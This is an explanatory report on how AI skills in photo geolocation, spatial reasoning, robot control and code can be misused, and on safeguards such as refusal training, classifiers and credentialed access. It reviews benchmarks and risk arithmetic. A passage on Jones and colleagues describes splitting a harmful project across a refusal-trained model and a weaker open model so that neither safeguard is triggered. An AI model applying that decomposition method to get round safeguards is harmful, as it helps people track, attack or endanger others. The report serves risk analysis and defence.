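# How AI skills in spatial reasoning, code and imagery can be misused, and which safeguards apply

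## Three general skills and the idea of dual use

General-purpose AI models, the programs behind services such as ChatGPT, Claude and Gemini, can do many tasks, whereas most older AI systems did one. The newer models can interpret photographs, work out where objects are and how they move, and write working software, among other things. The skills that help a rescue team find a lost hiker can also help a stalker find a former partner, and those that help a security engineer repair an insecure program can help an intruder break into a computer system.

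A tool, finding or skill is dual-use if it can serve both legitimate and harmful ends. Even a kitchen knife is dual-use, so the label alone is little help in judging a skill. The important questions are how much harm the skill makes possible and whether anyone can prevent that harm without giving up the benefit.

### From an image to an action

A multimodal model is an AI model that takes in images, and sometimes sound or video, as well as text. Vo (2026), in *From Pixels to Prompts*, a textbook on such models, divides their work into encoding, reasoning and decoding. In the common design a component called the vision encoder cuts the picture into small squares, typically 16 pixels by 16, and turns each square into a list of numbers, a "visual token". The encoder then adjusts each token in the light of all the others, so that the token for a patch of grey can carry the information that the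 grey belongs to a slate roof. A language model receives these tokens along with the user's question and produces its answer one piece of text at a time. At each step it computes

$$p(t_i \mid t_1, \dots, t_{i-1}, v_1, \dots, v_m),$$

the probability of the next piece of text $t_i$, given the text so far and the visual tokens $v_1, \dots, v_m$.

Qwen3-VL, for example, is an open-weight model, so anyone can download, run and alter it outside the developer's control. The *Qwen3-VL Technical Report* (2025) describes a vision encoder, a language model, and a small "merger" between them that compresses each two-by-two block of visual features into a single token. A square photograph 1,024 pixels on a side contains 4,096 patches of 16 by 16 pixels, which a merger of this kind would reduce to 1,024 tokens, about as many as in a page or two of prose.

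A model can name the place shown in a picture without the GPS coordinates that a phone stores with it. It produces a place name the same way it produces any other word. Roughly speaking, training on enormous numbers of captioned pictures has made "Dolomites" a likely next word when a picture shows certain arrangements of rocks and roofs.

Spatial reasoning means working out where things are, how they relate in space and how they move. The input may be a map, a photograph, a video or a three-dimensional scene. *Spatial Reasoning in Multimodal Large Language Models* (Liu, Xue and colleagues, 2025) separates static tasks (which building stands behind the church?) from dynamic ones (what would the square look like from the far side?). It also distinguishes rough relations such as "left of" from exact measurements, and describing an object by its own parts from describing it by its surroundings.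 *Multimodal Spatial Reasoning in the Large Model Era* (2025) extends the field to following directions through a building, arranging objects in a virtual room and choosing a robot's next movement.

To move anything in the physical world, however, a model has to work as an agent, carrying out a task over many steps by running code and using tools. It writes a program, runs it, reads the result or the error message, and edits the program. *Claude plays robotics* (Berman, Ilie and colleagues, 2026), a set of tests from Anthropic, the company that makes the Claude models, compared several ways of connecting a language model to a robot. The model could set the force of each motor step by step, write a controller program in Python, train a controller by trial and error, or give high-level commands, such as "forward" and "turn", to a controller that someone else had already trained. A model's score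 depended as much on the robot and the type of connection as on the model.

Code matters here partly because of speed. Real-time control of a legged robot takes about 83 commands a second, and the models that Berman and colleagues tested could issue only one every few seconds. They paused the simulator between commands, so slowness did not count against the models. A controller program, once written, runs at the speed of the computer. Models can also revise their code after seeing how it performs. On simple control tasks such as balancing a pendulum, most of the models did about equally well on the first try, and the newer ones pulled ahead on later tries, once they had results to work from.

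### How strong the skills are in late 2026

In February 2026, *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), a review of the science written with guidance from over 100 experts, listed counting objects in an image and reasoning about physical space among the things that leading systems did badly. The description of physical reasoning was soon out of date. In September, OpenAI released its GPT-6 Astra model with examples of three-dimensional models that Astra had built, including a car's transmission. *OpenAI's Astra model is shockingly good at robotics* (Williams, 2026) reports that the following week an OpenAI employee connected Astra to a cheap robot arm and some paintbrushes and had it copy a picture of the Golden Gate Bridge, and that it took five iterations to get a good painting.

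In November, the benchmarking firm Artificial Analysis published a more systematic test, *Can language models drive a humanoid robot?* (2026). Language models controlled a simulated humanoid with 29 joints, three-fingered hands and a camera in its head. For each of ten household and light industrial tasks, a model had five practice episodes, kept only the notes and code it had written, and was then tested on ten new scenes with a different room, layout and lighting. GPT-6.2 Astra, the successor to the September model, succeeded in 61 of its 100 scored episodes, and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 43. Astra never failed at playing a given melody on a toy piano, adding a number on an abacus or fitting a part onto a cart. The models did far worse at household chores. Across 90 episodes, they got a total of five dishes into the dishwasher and no laundry into the washing machine.

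Language models have real but very uneven spatial reasoning skills, which are improving so quickly that any claim about what they cannot do needs a date. According to Playground's *The Robot Frontier Is Accelerating* (2026), general language models now hold the top two places on an index of robot control, ahead of every system designed for robots, although most tasks on real robots remain unsolved. By Playground's measure, relative ability rose more than ninefold in three months, compared with 2.4-fold in the twelve months before.

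### Where the term comes from

In its older, narrower sense, dual use refers to civilian technology that also has a military use. The idea developed in trade control. From 1949, Western governments used a committee known as CoCom to coordinate what their companies could sell to the Soviet bloc. CoCom kept lists of arms, nuclear materials and dual-use technologies. It closed in 1994, and in 1996 the Wassenaar Arrangement, which now has 42 participating states, took over coordinating controls on conventional arms and dual-use goods.

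The idea of dual use already appeared in the Corson Report of 1982, which asked whether the openness of American universities was helping the Soviet military. *Is open robotics innovation a threat to international peace and security?* (2026) therefore dates the term too late when it credits the US Office of Technology Assessment with coining it in the 1990s. According to the National Academies' *Dual Use Research of Concern in the Life Sciences* (2017), the Corson committee wanted nearly all university research left open, but saw a small "gray area" where some limits might make sense. Research fell into this area only if it had dual use or a direct military application, belonged to a fast-moving field, would give an adversary a short-term military benefit, and involved knowledge that only the United States or friendly nations had. The committee was asking about findings, which are much harder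 to stop than physical goods, and the Reagan administration chose not to control the gray area at all.

Biology widened the term further. After the anthrax letters of 2001, the US government tightened its rules on dangerous pathogens, and in 2005 it set up an advisory board on biosecurity. Federal policies on "dual use research of concern" followed in 2012 and 2014. The National Institutes of Health's *Dual-Use Research* (2016) reserves that phrase for the small part of life sciences research that someone could directly misapply to threaten public health, agriculture, the environment or national security. The words "of concern" make such a policy workable, since a great deal of biology could help somebody do harm. These policies also cover harmful users other than armies.

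The narrow sense of dual use is still current, and *Dual use in biology and biomedicine* (Lentzos, 2015) gives it as the standard meaning in arms control. Legal definitions vary. *Evolution of Different Dual-use Concepts in International and National Law* (2014) surveys treaties and export rules that variously contrast civilian with military uses, peaceful with non-peaceful, legitimate with illegitimate, and benevolent with malevolent. The broad sense, which contrasts legitimate with harmful uses, suits general-purpose AI best because it also covers misuse by private individuals, such as stalkers.

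*The Malicious Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Brundage, Avin and colleagues, February 2018) did more than any other text to bring the idea of dual use into AI. Brundage, Avin and colleagues called AI dual-use "in the same sense that human intelligence is", because some tasks that need intelligence are harmless and others are not. They pointed out that a program that searches software for flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and that a drone delivering a parcel need not differ much from one delivering a bomb. They expected AI to make existing attacks cheaper, so that more people could carry them out, attacks would be more frequent and more targets would be worth attacking. These were forecasts for about the next five years that grew out of a 2017 workshop in Oxford, before today's general-purpose models existed.

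### One photograph and three people who ask about it

Suppose a woman on a walking holiday posts a photo of the view from her hut, showing a tin roof, a church in the valley and a notched ridge. Two days later she has not come home, and a rescue team gives the photo to a multimodal model and asks, "Where is this?" A journalist who received the same photo from a source asks the same question to check the source's story. The man she moved away from last year also asks it, to find out where she is.

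The model can give the same answer in all three cases, down to the name of the valley. Geolocation means inferring from content alone where a photograph was taken or where a person lives, and both its legitimate and harmful uses are ordinary. *Updated Test of 24 LLMs for Geolocation*, published by GIJN, a network of investigative journalists, describes 500 trials in which the research group Bellingcat compared how well models locate photographs, both against each other and against Google Lens. Privacy International's *Nowhere to Hide?* acknowledges that journalism may benefit, but also lists covert surveillance, threats against women, and doxxing (publishing someone's private details so that others can find them) as possible uses. It adds that most people do not know these tools work on photographs without GPS data.

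With patience, the man could have compared the ridge with online maps himself, so the model helped him less than its answer suggests. Marginal risk is the risk a model adds beyond what existing tools and information already allow. It can still be large where the model removes a bottleneck, meaning whatever most limits a harmful project's success, such as a lack of skill, labour or materials. For finding people, the bottleneck has mostly been labour. Anthropic's *Measuring tactical intelligence targeting and conventional weapons capabilities of AI models* (2026) argues that cost has protected people from this kind of search more than secrecy has, because the data was often available but analysts were expensive. A general-purpose model now does part of the analyst's job. Its accuracy is usually measured by the median distance error, the distance within which half of its guesses fall. For the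 best model in Anthropic's test, this was 37 kilometres.

The developer of the model has only the picture and three words to go on, and can't tell from them what the person asking will do next. Developers can still limit misuse in several ways. They can train a model to decline harmful requests (refusal training), or run a separate program that flags or blocks requests or answers that look harmful (a classifier). They can give verified users abilities that they withhold from the public (tiered access), or attach a signed record or hidden watermark that shows how an image was made (provenance marking).

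### The kinds of misuse, and the evidence on them

Five kinds of misuse draw on these skills:

- locating and watching people, which includes working out that two online accounts belong to the same person;
- writing weapons software, chiefly the programs that let a drone find its way and follow a target;
- attacking computer systems by finding flaws in software and exploiting them;
- getting help with dangerous laboratory work, that is, work towards biological or chemical weapons;
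- making false or abusive images, for fraud and blackmail or to show people in sexual scenes they never agreed to.

Researchers have not covered these misuses evenly. Bengio and colleagues devote a section each to cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, and criminal use of AI-made content, but none to tracking individuals or to conventional weapons. They deliberately leave privacy to other bodies. Anthropic published its tests on tracking and conventional weapons only in September 2026, and describes cybersecurity and biology as among the best-studied areas of misuse.

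The evidence also differs in kind. Theoretical arguments, which make up most of what Brundage and colleagues wrote, can show that a route to harm exists, but not that anyone has taken it. Tests of models show what a model can do under fixed conditions, usually in a simulation and without a person helping. They can therefore overstate what would work in the field and understate what a determined user could do with a model. Trials with people measure uplift, which is how much more a person achieves with a model than with the other means available. Anthropic says its own tests do not measure uplift directly. Cases that developers find on their live services prove that real people attempt misuse, but reveal little about attempts that went unnoticed or ran on someone else's model. Counts of harm come closest to measuring what the public cares about, but they are patchy even for scams and sexual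 images. Bengio and colleagues find that the harm in these areas is well documented, but that systematic data on its extent are scarce.

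## Why the useful and the harmful ability are hard to separate

The rescue team, the journalist and the man looking for his former partner all sent the same photograph with the same three words. Any rule based only on the photograph and the words has to treat all three requests alike. This is the simplest obstacle to keeping a useful ability while removing the harmful one. There are several others, and their importance depends a lot on the kind of misuse.

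### The purpose is not in the request

*Access Controls Will Solve the Dual-Use Dilemma* (Wybitul, 2025) opens with a question about which features of viral surface proteins human antibodies recognise. A vaccine researcher might ask it, and so might someone who wants to use a virus to cause harm. Refusing to answer would fail the researcher, but answering may help the person who intends harm. Computer security has the same problem. *Protecting Society from AI Misuse* (Anderljung and Hazell, 2023) notes that criminals and security professionals both have reason to ask how best to hack a network.

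Models already take some account of a request's purpose. Refusal training makes their answers depend on how legitimate a request looks, and classifiers can read the whole conversation. But as Wybitul notes, the user supplies this context and can make it up. Making a model harder to trick doesn't help much, because even a model that nobody can trick has no reliable information about who is asking.

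The argument applies to fewer cases than it first seems to. A request for a nude picture of a named classmate gives the developer enough information to refuse it. Some entire tools are also clearly harmful. Anderljung and Hazell give the example of DeepNude, an application that removed people's clothing in photographs, and think the world is better off without it. Only ambiguous requests are a problem, and in some fields they are a small share of the total. Wybitul estimates that even a crude system that required verification for every question about pathogens would affect only 0.85% of queries. The share must be far larger for code, since looking for flaws in programs is everyday work.

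### Harmful projects made of harmless steps

Even when a request reveals its purpose, the person can often break it into smaller requests. A project that a model would refuse to help with may consist of ordinary questions that it would answer individually. The harm then comes from the combined answers, which the developer may never see together.

Jones, Dragan and Steinhardt (2024), in *Adversaries Can Misuse Combinations of Safe Models*, tested whether a person could misuse models by combining them. They paired capable commercial models, trained to refuse harmful requests, with weaker ones that anyone could download. On a set of harmful programming tasks, one pair succeeded 43% of the time, although neither model alone succeeded much more than 3% of the time. This did not require bypassing the stronger model's safeguards, and a developer who tested either model by itself would have seen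 almost no sign of the risk.

The size of the effect varied a lot. Another of the weaker models scored about 25% alone and only 31% with the same strong partner. The researchers also used language models, not security professionals, to write the tasks and grade the results, and every model in the study is long out of date. The 43% figure therefore deserves little weight in 2026, but the argument doesn't depend on it.

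A better objection is that splitting a project takes understanding. Someone who can break a hard task into the right harmless pieces and combine the answers already has much of the knowledge he would otherwise ask for. Jones and colleagues accept a version of this, agreeing that a person who could do the whole job unaided gains nothing from the models. But they had a model do the splitting in some of their tests, so a lack of understanding is less of a barrier than it was.

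Splitting a harmful project into pieces also works less well when the pieces are unusual. The Chemical Weapons Convention lists precursors as well as finished weapons, and Wybitul takes this as evidence that experts can sometimes identify the telling components of a harmful project and control those. Such a list is hard to imagine for tracking people or guiding drones, where the components are ordinary tasks like reading a street sign or smoothing a noisy signal.

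### Removable knowledge and general skill

If developers can't separate harmful requests from useful ones, they may be able to remove the dangerous ability from the model. This is most promising when the ability consists of specific facts. Few people need to know how to handle one particular pathogen, and a model without that knowledge could still do nearly everything else. Similarly, OpenAI filtered violent and sexual pictures out of the training data for its image generator DALL-E 2. Anderljung and Hazell explain that this kind of filtering makes a model worse at producing such pictures.

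Following a moving car through a video takes the same calculation for a sports broadcaster as for a weapon. Working out which valley a photo shows from a church and a ridge draws on knowledge of architecture, plants, road markings and much else, and a developer who deleted all that knowledge would badly damage the model.

A drug discovery program that steers chemists away from toxic molecules has to be able to predict toxicity. Anderljung and Hazell report that in 2021 two researchers used such a program to list more than 40,000 toxins in a few hours. The toxicity was only predicted, and nobody had made the molecules. It would be very hard to keep the safety feature and remove the dangerous one, because both rely on the same ability to predict toxicity.

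Removing an ability after training, which researchers call unlearning, is difficult even when everyone agrees on what should go. Wybitul lists problems that earlier studies found: abilities are hard to define, hard to remove without side effects and hard to trace to particular training data, and many methods hide the knowledge without erasing it. Developers can instead filter the data before training. The developers of the Beam model, for example, left out collections of working attacks and malware source code. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) still describes the model's offensive ability on a set of 50 hacking challenges as "competent but clearly bounded". Presumably a good part of that ability came from ordinary programming skill. Measuring how much the filter removed would require comparing Beam with an otherwise identical model trained on unfiltered data.

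Statistical evidence also suggests that dangerous and general abilities rise together. In *Safetywashing*, Ren, Basart and colleagues (2024) combined the results of 26 chat models on a dozen ordinary benchmarks into one score for general ability, then compared it with a test of knowledge relevant to weapons and cyberattacks. The rank correlation, which is 1 when two tests put the models in the same order, was 0.88 for biology, 0.81 for chemistry and 0.86 for cybersecurity. (The paper prints these as negative numbers because it treats less of this knowledge as safer.) For comparison, scores on the SAT and ACT maths tests, which measure much the same thing, correlate at about 0.82.

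The more capable models, however, did somewhat worse on three tests of resistance to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get past a model's refusals. *Frontier AI Risk Management Framework in Practice* (2025) compared models' hazardous biological knowledge with their refusal rates and concluded that the two may be independent. On this evidence, models gain dangerous knowledge as their general abilities improve, but safeguards have to be built separately.

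Newer data mostly fit this picture. *Benchmark correlations*, by the research institute Epoch AI, reports a median rank correlation of 0.73 between pairs of benchmarks, and 0.68 even when the two come from different fields, such as mathematics and coding. Epoch AI warns that a wide range of release dates inflates these figures, because a 2025 model outscores a 2019 model on almost any benchmark. Biology scores have also kept rising. *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI* (Ellison, Lee and colleagues, 2026) found that many test tasks were no longer informative, and that recent gains were concentrated in difficult tasks that might matter for real-world risk.

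All of these correlations come from models whose developers mostly weren't trying to separate the abilities, so a developer who tried might do better. This matters for Anthropic's Mythos Preview, for example. Epoch AI's *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026) combined about fifteen cyber benchmarks and put the model roughly seven months ahead of the trend, with a plausible range of three to thirteen months.

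Sources disagree about what caused the jump in Claude Mythos Preview's security skills. *Claude Mythos Preview Raises Security Worries* reports that Anthropic did not train the model on security tasks, and that its skills arose from training in coding, reasoning and autonomous work. The blog post *Thoughts On Claude Mythos* (2026) suggests that the cause was explicit reinforcement learning, meaning training by trial and reward. If the first account is right, making a model much better at programming also makes it much better at breaking into computer systems. If special training was responsible, a developer could leave it out, perhaps without losing much else.

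Anthropic later restricted access to the ability. When classifiers on its Fable 5 model detect cyber work, an older model, Opus 4.8, takes over. Anthropic reports that Fable 5 therefore does about as well as Opus 4.8 on cyber tests, while Mythos 5 scores far higher.

### Every step has to work

A dangerous ability does harm only as part of a project, and most projects need other things too. If a project has $n$ steps and all of them must succeed, its chance of success is

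$$P = p_1 \times p_2 \times \cdots \times p_n,$$

where each $p_i$ is the chance that a step works, given that the earlier ones did.

Suppose a project needs expert software, materials, and a final stage that works half the time (the numbers here are invented). An AI model raises the chance of getting the software right from 0.2 to 0.8. How much this improves the project's overall chance of success depends on the chance of getting the materials.

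| Chance of getting the materials | Success without the model | Success with the model | Extra successes per 1,000 attempts |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 0.9 | 9% | 36% | 270 |
| 0.01 | 0.1% | 0.4% | 3 |

The model makes success four times as likely in both rows, so a headline about "four times the risk" would be accurate for either, but the difference in actual harm is enormous. Three extra successes per thousand attempts would do little harm if each were a stolen password, but a great deal if each were an epidemic, which is one reason to take even small changes seriously in biology. Developers and government institutes now treat a major AI-enabled attack as a credible concern, according to the Belfer Center's *A Pre-mortem on The First Major AI-Enabled Terrorism Event*.

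Some misuses, such as breaking into a computer system or locating a stranger, have no materials step because they need hardly any equipment. Drones need parts and somewhere to build them, and Anthropic expects access to materials and manufacturing equipment to remain an important constraint "for now". The formula also helps defenders, since making any one step very unlikely makes the whole misuse very unlikely. Anderljung and Hazell think that for toxins, controls outside AI, such as requiring chemical suppliers to screen orders, probably matter more than restrictions on models.

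Risk analysts use quantitative models to estimate risks from AI. *A Methodology for Quantitative AI Risk Modeling* (2025) uses historical rates and case studies to estimate each quantity without language models, then estimates it again with language models. The difference is the marginal risk. *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse* (2025) treats each stage of an attack as either a success or a failure. The paper calls this a strong assumption because a partial success can also matter, for instance by raising the victim's recovery costs.

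Simply multiplying the probabilities of each step can also mislead, because people can often retry a step. Someone with a 0.2 chance of getting a program to work has an 89% chance of succeeding at least once in ten independent tries, so the model may save a patient person time more than it changes the outcome. Retrying is riskier for steps such as buying controlled materials, where repeated attempts could lead to arrest.

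Skill is also unevenly spread. Suppose one person in ten has a 90% chance of succeeding at each of two steps and everyone else has a 10% chance. The average chance at each step is 18%, and multiplying the averages gives about 3%. The true average rate of success at both steps is 9%, because the same few people do well at both. A general model may also help with several steps at once. Raising the chance of success at each of three steps from 20% to 80% makes overall success 64 times as likely.

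### What happens when searching gets cheap

Locating people has few steps, and for most of us the main protection has been that nobody would go to the trouble. Suppose that finding a certain person is worth $V$ to somebody, that a search succeeds with probability $q$ and takes $h$ hours at a cost of $w$ an hour, and that the expected cost of getting caught is $s$. The search is worthwhile if

$$qV > hw + s.$$

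In another invented example, a search takes 20 hours of an analyst's time at \$50 an hour, works half the time and carries no risk of punishment. Only people worth more than \$2,000 to the searcher are worth looking for. If a model cuts the work to one hour of supervision and \$5 of computing, the threshold falls to \$110. The number of additional people exposed depends on how many fall between the two thresholds. If each halving of the threshold doubles the number of people above it, the pool of worthwhile targets grows about eighteenfold, even though the available data about them is unchanged.

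Anthropic found savings of hours per case in its tests and expects two groups to benefit. Individuals and small groups could do searches that were previously beyond them, and well-resourced organisations could go through data they already hold but lack the analysts to read.

The man with the photograph doesn't quite fit this argument. He is determined to find one person and doesn't mind spending his evenings on it, so the search was already worthwhile for him. The model helps him mainly by raising $q$, because he lacks an analyst's skill. The reduction in labour matters most for people nobody would previously have bothered to look for, such as a minor figure at a protest or someone who wrote an annoying review.

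The inequality also shows why enforcement matters more as labour gets cheaper. With an expected penalty of \$5,000 added to the same example, the threshold falls only from \$12,000 to \$10,110, and the pool grows by about a fifth.

More attempts at misuse need not mean proportionally more harm. Email made it almost free to contact strangers, but Anderljung and Hazell cite an estimate that people would see 300 times as much spam if companies had not invested in filters. Mail providers can block spam before it reaches the victim, whereas no one can intervene when a person studies a public photograph, except perhaps the company whose model he uses.

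### Rare misuse and false alarms

That company could run a classifier on every request. Suppose 1 request in 10,000 is harmful, and the classifier catches 95% of the harmful ones and wrongly flags 1% of the rest. This sounds like a good classifier. In a million requests there are 100 harmful ones, of which it catches 95. It also flags 1% of the 999,900 harmless requests, which is 9,999. The share of flags that are correct is

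$$\frac{95}{95 + 9{,}999} \approx 0.94\%,$$

or fewer than 1 in 100.

Catching the last 5% of harmful requests would barely raise the share of flags that are correct, because nearly all flags come from harmless requests. That share depends mainly on the false-alarm rate, which Wybitul puts at around 0.5% for Constitutional Classifiers, a system from Anthropic. At that rate, with the other numbers unchanged, just under 2% of flags would be correct. For half to be correct, the classifier could wrongly flag only about 1 in 10,500 harmless requests.

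A classifier can be useful even if few of the requests it flags are harmful, but this limits what a developer can reasonably do about a single flag. Calling the police would be absurd, whereas passing the request to a weaker model or keeping a more detailed log would do much less harm to an innocent user.

Judging whole accounts over time makes misusers easier to identify. Anderljung and Hazell recommend this approach, since a person whose outputs repeatedly look suspicious is more likely to be a misuser than one who trips a filter once. Suppose 1 account in 10,000 belongs to someone whose every request is harmful. With the same classifier, each flag multiplies the odds that an account is harmful by 95. If the first request is flagged, the chance that the account is harmful is still under 1%. It rises to 47% if the first two are flagged, and to almost 99% if the first three are.

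This calculation wrongly assumes that false alarms fall on harmless users at random. A security engineer sets off the classifier repeatedly for the same innocent reason. Suppose 10 in every 10,000 accounts belong to such professionals, and the classifier flags 60% of their requests. The overall false-alarm rate hardly changes, but the chance that an account with three flags in a row is harmful drops from 99% to 28%, because about two such accounts now belong to professionals for every 0.9 that belong to misusers. A long history of requests lets the developer identify people who work on a sensitive subject very well, but distinguishing the professionals from the criminals requires information about them that isn't in their requests.

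Patient misusers can also leave little evidence in their account history by splitting up a project or spreading it over several services. When people run open-weight models on their own machines, the developer has no account history.

### Restriction, marginal risk and access

Anderljung and Hazell generally prefer not to restrict abilities. They describe misuse as a chain in which someone acquires an ability, the misuse causes harm, and society responds. Measures late in the chain can be based on what the person actually did, which is partly why police forces mostly investigate crimes after the fact. They argue that restricting an ability early is warranted if later measures are not enough, the potential harm is great, and the restriction can limit misuse without limiting much legitimate use. Nuclear weapons, for example, easily meet the first two conditions.

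They also propose a formula for the trade-off:

$$\frac{\text{misuses}}{\text{uses}} \times \frac{\text{average harm}}{\text{average benefit}} \times \frac{\text{true-positive rate}}{\text{false-positive rate}} \times \frac{\text{effect on misuses}}{\text{effect on uses}}$$

A result above 1 favours the restriction. With the classifier from the example, and a flag that blocks harmful and harmless requests equally well, the first factor is 1/9,999 and the third is 95. Blocking is then worthwhile if the average misuse does more than about 105 times as much harm as the average blocked use does good. That seems likely for help with a biological weapon but doubtful for help with naming a valley. The formula's weakness is that hardly anybody knows the average harm, which a few disasters can dominate.

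Kapoor, Bommasani and colleagues (2024), in *On the Societal Impact of Open Foundation Models*, object to blaming a model for harm that people could do without it. Under their framework, an analyst specifies the threat, describes the existing risk and defences, shows what the model adds, considers how easily defences could adapt, and states the remaining uncertainty. Six of the seven earlier misuse studies they checked left out part of this analysis.

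When Kapoor and colleagues applied their framework, they found that open-weight models added considerable risk for sexual images made without consent, but little for automated searches for software flaws. The second finding is now out of date. It relied on their stated assumption that better models would not dramatically change the balance between attackers and defenders. Judgements of marginal risk therefore need a date, as do claims about what models can't do.

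In *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) report that most organisations do not even list possible misuses systematically. The *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (2026) finds that most evaluations still do not systematically compare models with existing alternatives.

A poorly chosen baseline can also let risk build up across releases. According to *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025), the third version of Google DeepMind's safety framework allows the company to justify a release by comparing its marginal risk with what competitors have already released. If every company accepts a model up to 5% riskier than the riskiest one available, risk could rise by as much as 63% after ten releases, even though no single release raises it by more than 5%. Marginal risk is the right measure of what one release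 adds, but someone also has to track the total risk.

To supply the missing fact about the user, Wybitul proposes that providers sort sensitive answers into categories and open each one only to people with suitable credentials. For moderate risks, an identity check costing under \$2 per user might be enough. For high risks, a user might need an official certificate for work with dangerous pathogens. If the provider asks for credentials only where it would otherwise have refused, legitimate users can only gain. Asking for them where the model now answers freely would make access harder, and linking names to questions creates a risk of surveillance. Researchers in countries that don't issue the right certificates could be denied access. The paper calls the scheme a high-level proposal, although its title suggests something more.

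This approach fits some misuses much better than others. Virologists and security engineers have employers and qualifications that a provider can check. *Asymmetry by Design* (2025) discusses similar schemes for cyber defenders, including classifiers that would let trusted researchers through. But most people who want to know where a photograph was taken have no relevant employer or qualification to check, and no credential shows that someone is not a stalker. The man looking for his former partner would pass an identity check, though it might still deter him because the provider would have his name if something happened to her.

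Access controls also work only while few models have the ability. *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (2026) cites research that puts open-weight models 6 to 12 months behind the best proprietary ones. In computer security, defenders with early access can use those months to find and fix flaws before everyone has the same tools. But a photograph already online will contain the same information in a year, and models will be better at extracting it.

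## Tests of locating people from photographs and text

A photo can reveal where it was taken even after its GPS data is deleted, because the image itself contains clues. Text can also reveal a location, and sometimes a name.

### How a scene gives away its location

GeoGuessr is a browser game in which players guess where Google Street View images come from. Georgia Tech (2026) describes how Radu Casapu, the world champion at the time, located a picture of a country road. A white house with a red hipped roof suggested Spain or Portugal. Trees that looked like eucalyptus narrowed this to northern Portugal or the Spanish region of Galicia. The signposts were flat and wide, which is common in Spain but not in Portugal, so Casapu correctly chose Galicia.

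Different models use much the same clues to locate photographs. *Doxing via the Lens* (Luo, Lu and colleagues, 2025) collected the clues that three models gave for photographs of homes they had placed in the right metropolitan area. The clues fell into 102 categories, and the ten most common included building styles, vegetation, lighting, licence plates, the text on street signs, and rubbish bins. Blurring the most obvious clues gave limited protection, because the models could use the others.

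It isn't clear that models reason from the clues they list. *GeoRC* (Talreja, Diao and colleagues, 2026) compared models' explanations with 800 written by champion-level players, covering 500 scenes. The best model scored 90% for accuracy against the players' 96%, but the models' explanations were often vague or mentioned things that weren't in the picture. James Hays, one of the researchers, told Georgia Tech that the models probably recognise a place from many signals at once and then look for evidence to support the answer. If Hays is right, asking a model which clues it used is a poor way to decide what to crop out before posting a photo.

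### Anthropic's photograph test and the GeoGuessr comparison

In September 2026, Anthropic published a test on 6,000 geotagged photos from Flickr, a photo-sharing site. The researchers balanced the photos by continent and removed those that nobody could place, such as extreme close-ups. The models saw only the picture, with no metadata, image search or other tools.

| Model | Median distance error | Photos placed within 1 km |
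| --- | --- | --- |
| Mythos Preview | 37.0 km | 23.7% |
| Mythos 5 | 47.2 km | 23.1% |
| Opus 5 | 181 km | 18.0% |
| Sonnet 5 | 384 km | 9.9% |
| Kimi K3 (open-weight) | 385 km | 16.7% |

Median error overstates how much a stalker without access to the best model, Mythos Preview, would lose by using Kimi K3 instead. Mythos Preview's median error is about a tenth of Kimi K3's, but it placed only 1.4 times as many photos within 1 km. Kimi K3 and Sonnet 5 have the same median error, even though Kimi K3 placed photos within 1 km much more often.

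Anthropic attributes the improvement from Opus 5 to the Mythos models to better vision and more knowledge of the world. One photo showed a pub in Cape Town called the Stag's Head. Mythos 5 correctly answered Cape Town, but Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 kept returning to a better-known pub of that name in New Zealand and guessed Melbourne and Wellington.

No people have been tested on these 6,000 photos, so Anthropic took its human comparison from 458 GeoGuessr duels. The median error was 151 km for players in the top division (the best 0.01%), 174 km for the division below, and 1,714 km for the much weaker Gold Division. Based on this comparison, Anthropic says the best models are "approaching superhuman" at locating outdoor photos.

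This comparison is fairly rough. The players saw Street View images, which often show nondescript roads, whereas people usually upload photos to Flickr because there is something to see in them. But the players could look around and move along the road, while the models had only a single image.

A November 2026 study put models and champions in the same places. Mao, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *GeoGuesser Bench*, gave 23 models 42 rounds from the finals of the 2023 and 2024 GeoGuessr world championships. Each model could turn the camera, zoom and move down the street, for up to 40 steps. Mao and colleagues scored a guess that missed by $d$ kilometres with a formula that approximates the game's own:

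$$S(d) = 5000\, e^{-10d/14917}.$$

The best model, Claude Opus 4.8, averaged 4,352 points, equivalent to a miss of about 207 km. The better of the two finalists in each round averaged 4,770, or about 70 km. When the researchers stopped the models from moving, Opus 4.8's average rose to 4,646 points, or about 110 km, and most other models also improved, mainly because they no longer ran out of steps.

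The champions were still ahead, though the conditions weren't equal. Counting the better of two guesses helped the humans, as did having a map to click on, but they had only a minute per round. Mao and colleagues didn't test either Mythos model. Casapu thinks perhaps a handful of players can still beat the top models.

Who wins the game matters little for privacy, because the formula gives a guess 10 km away 4,967 out of 5,000 points, almost as many as a guess on the right street. In a separate task, Mao and colleagues asked models to name the place they were in. The five strongest models answered 82% to 89% of the questions about countries correctly, but only 27% to 45% of those about streets.

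### Why the scores differ so much

In published tests, the share of photos located to within 1 km ranges from almost none to 61%, mostly because researchers set up the tests differently.

Test results depend mostly on which pictures are used. Grainge, Waheed and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Geolocation Capabilities, Limitations and Societal Risks of Generative Vision-Language Models*, tested 25 models on four sets of images. GPT-4.1 did best, placing 61% of the pictures within 1 km in a set that imitates social media posts. About 85% of the pictures in that set contain some text. The same model placed 19% of 3,000 ordinary Flickr photos within 1 km, and only 11.6% of street views from around the world even within 100 km.

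Luo and colleagues took 500 iPhone photos in six Californian urban areas, staging selfies and scenes around private homes. They gave the photos to 13 models and to 268 people recruited online, who could search the web but had little or no experience of geolocation. The people's median error was 37 km, the same as Mythos Preview's in Anthropic's test. This doesn't mean untrained people are as good as Mythos Preview, because Anthropic's photos came from every inhabited continent rather than a single state.

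The comparison within the Californian study is much fairer, because people and models saw the same photos. California's privacy law treats a location as "precise" if it is accurate to within 564 metres. Gemini 2.5 Pro located 19.7% of the photos that precisely and GPT-5 located 17.4%, compared with 6.0% for the people. On average, the models' accuracy was about 11 percentage points lower for photos of homes than for photos of people in public places.

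Refusals can raise or lower a model's score, depending on how a test counts them. In the Californian study, GPT-4o had the smallest median error, 400 metres, but it answered only 13% of the time. Counting every photo, it gave a precise location for 6.0%, no better than the untrained people. Grainge and colleagues counted missing answers as failures, so OpenAI's o4-mini scored below much older models because it gave no usable answer 61% of the time, often because it refused. Yet in Bellingcat's first trial, in June 2025, o4-mini-high, the same model set to reason for longer, clearly performed best.

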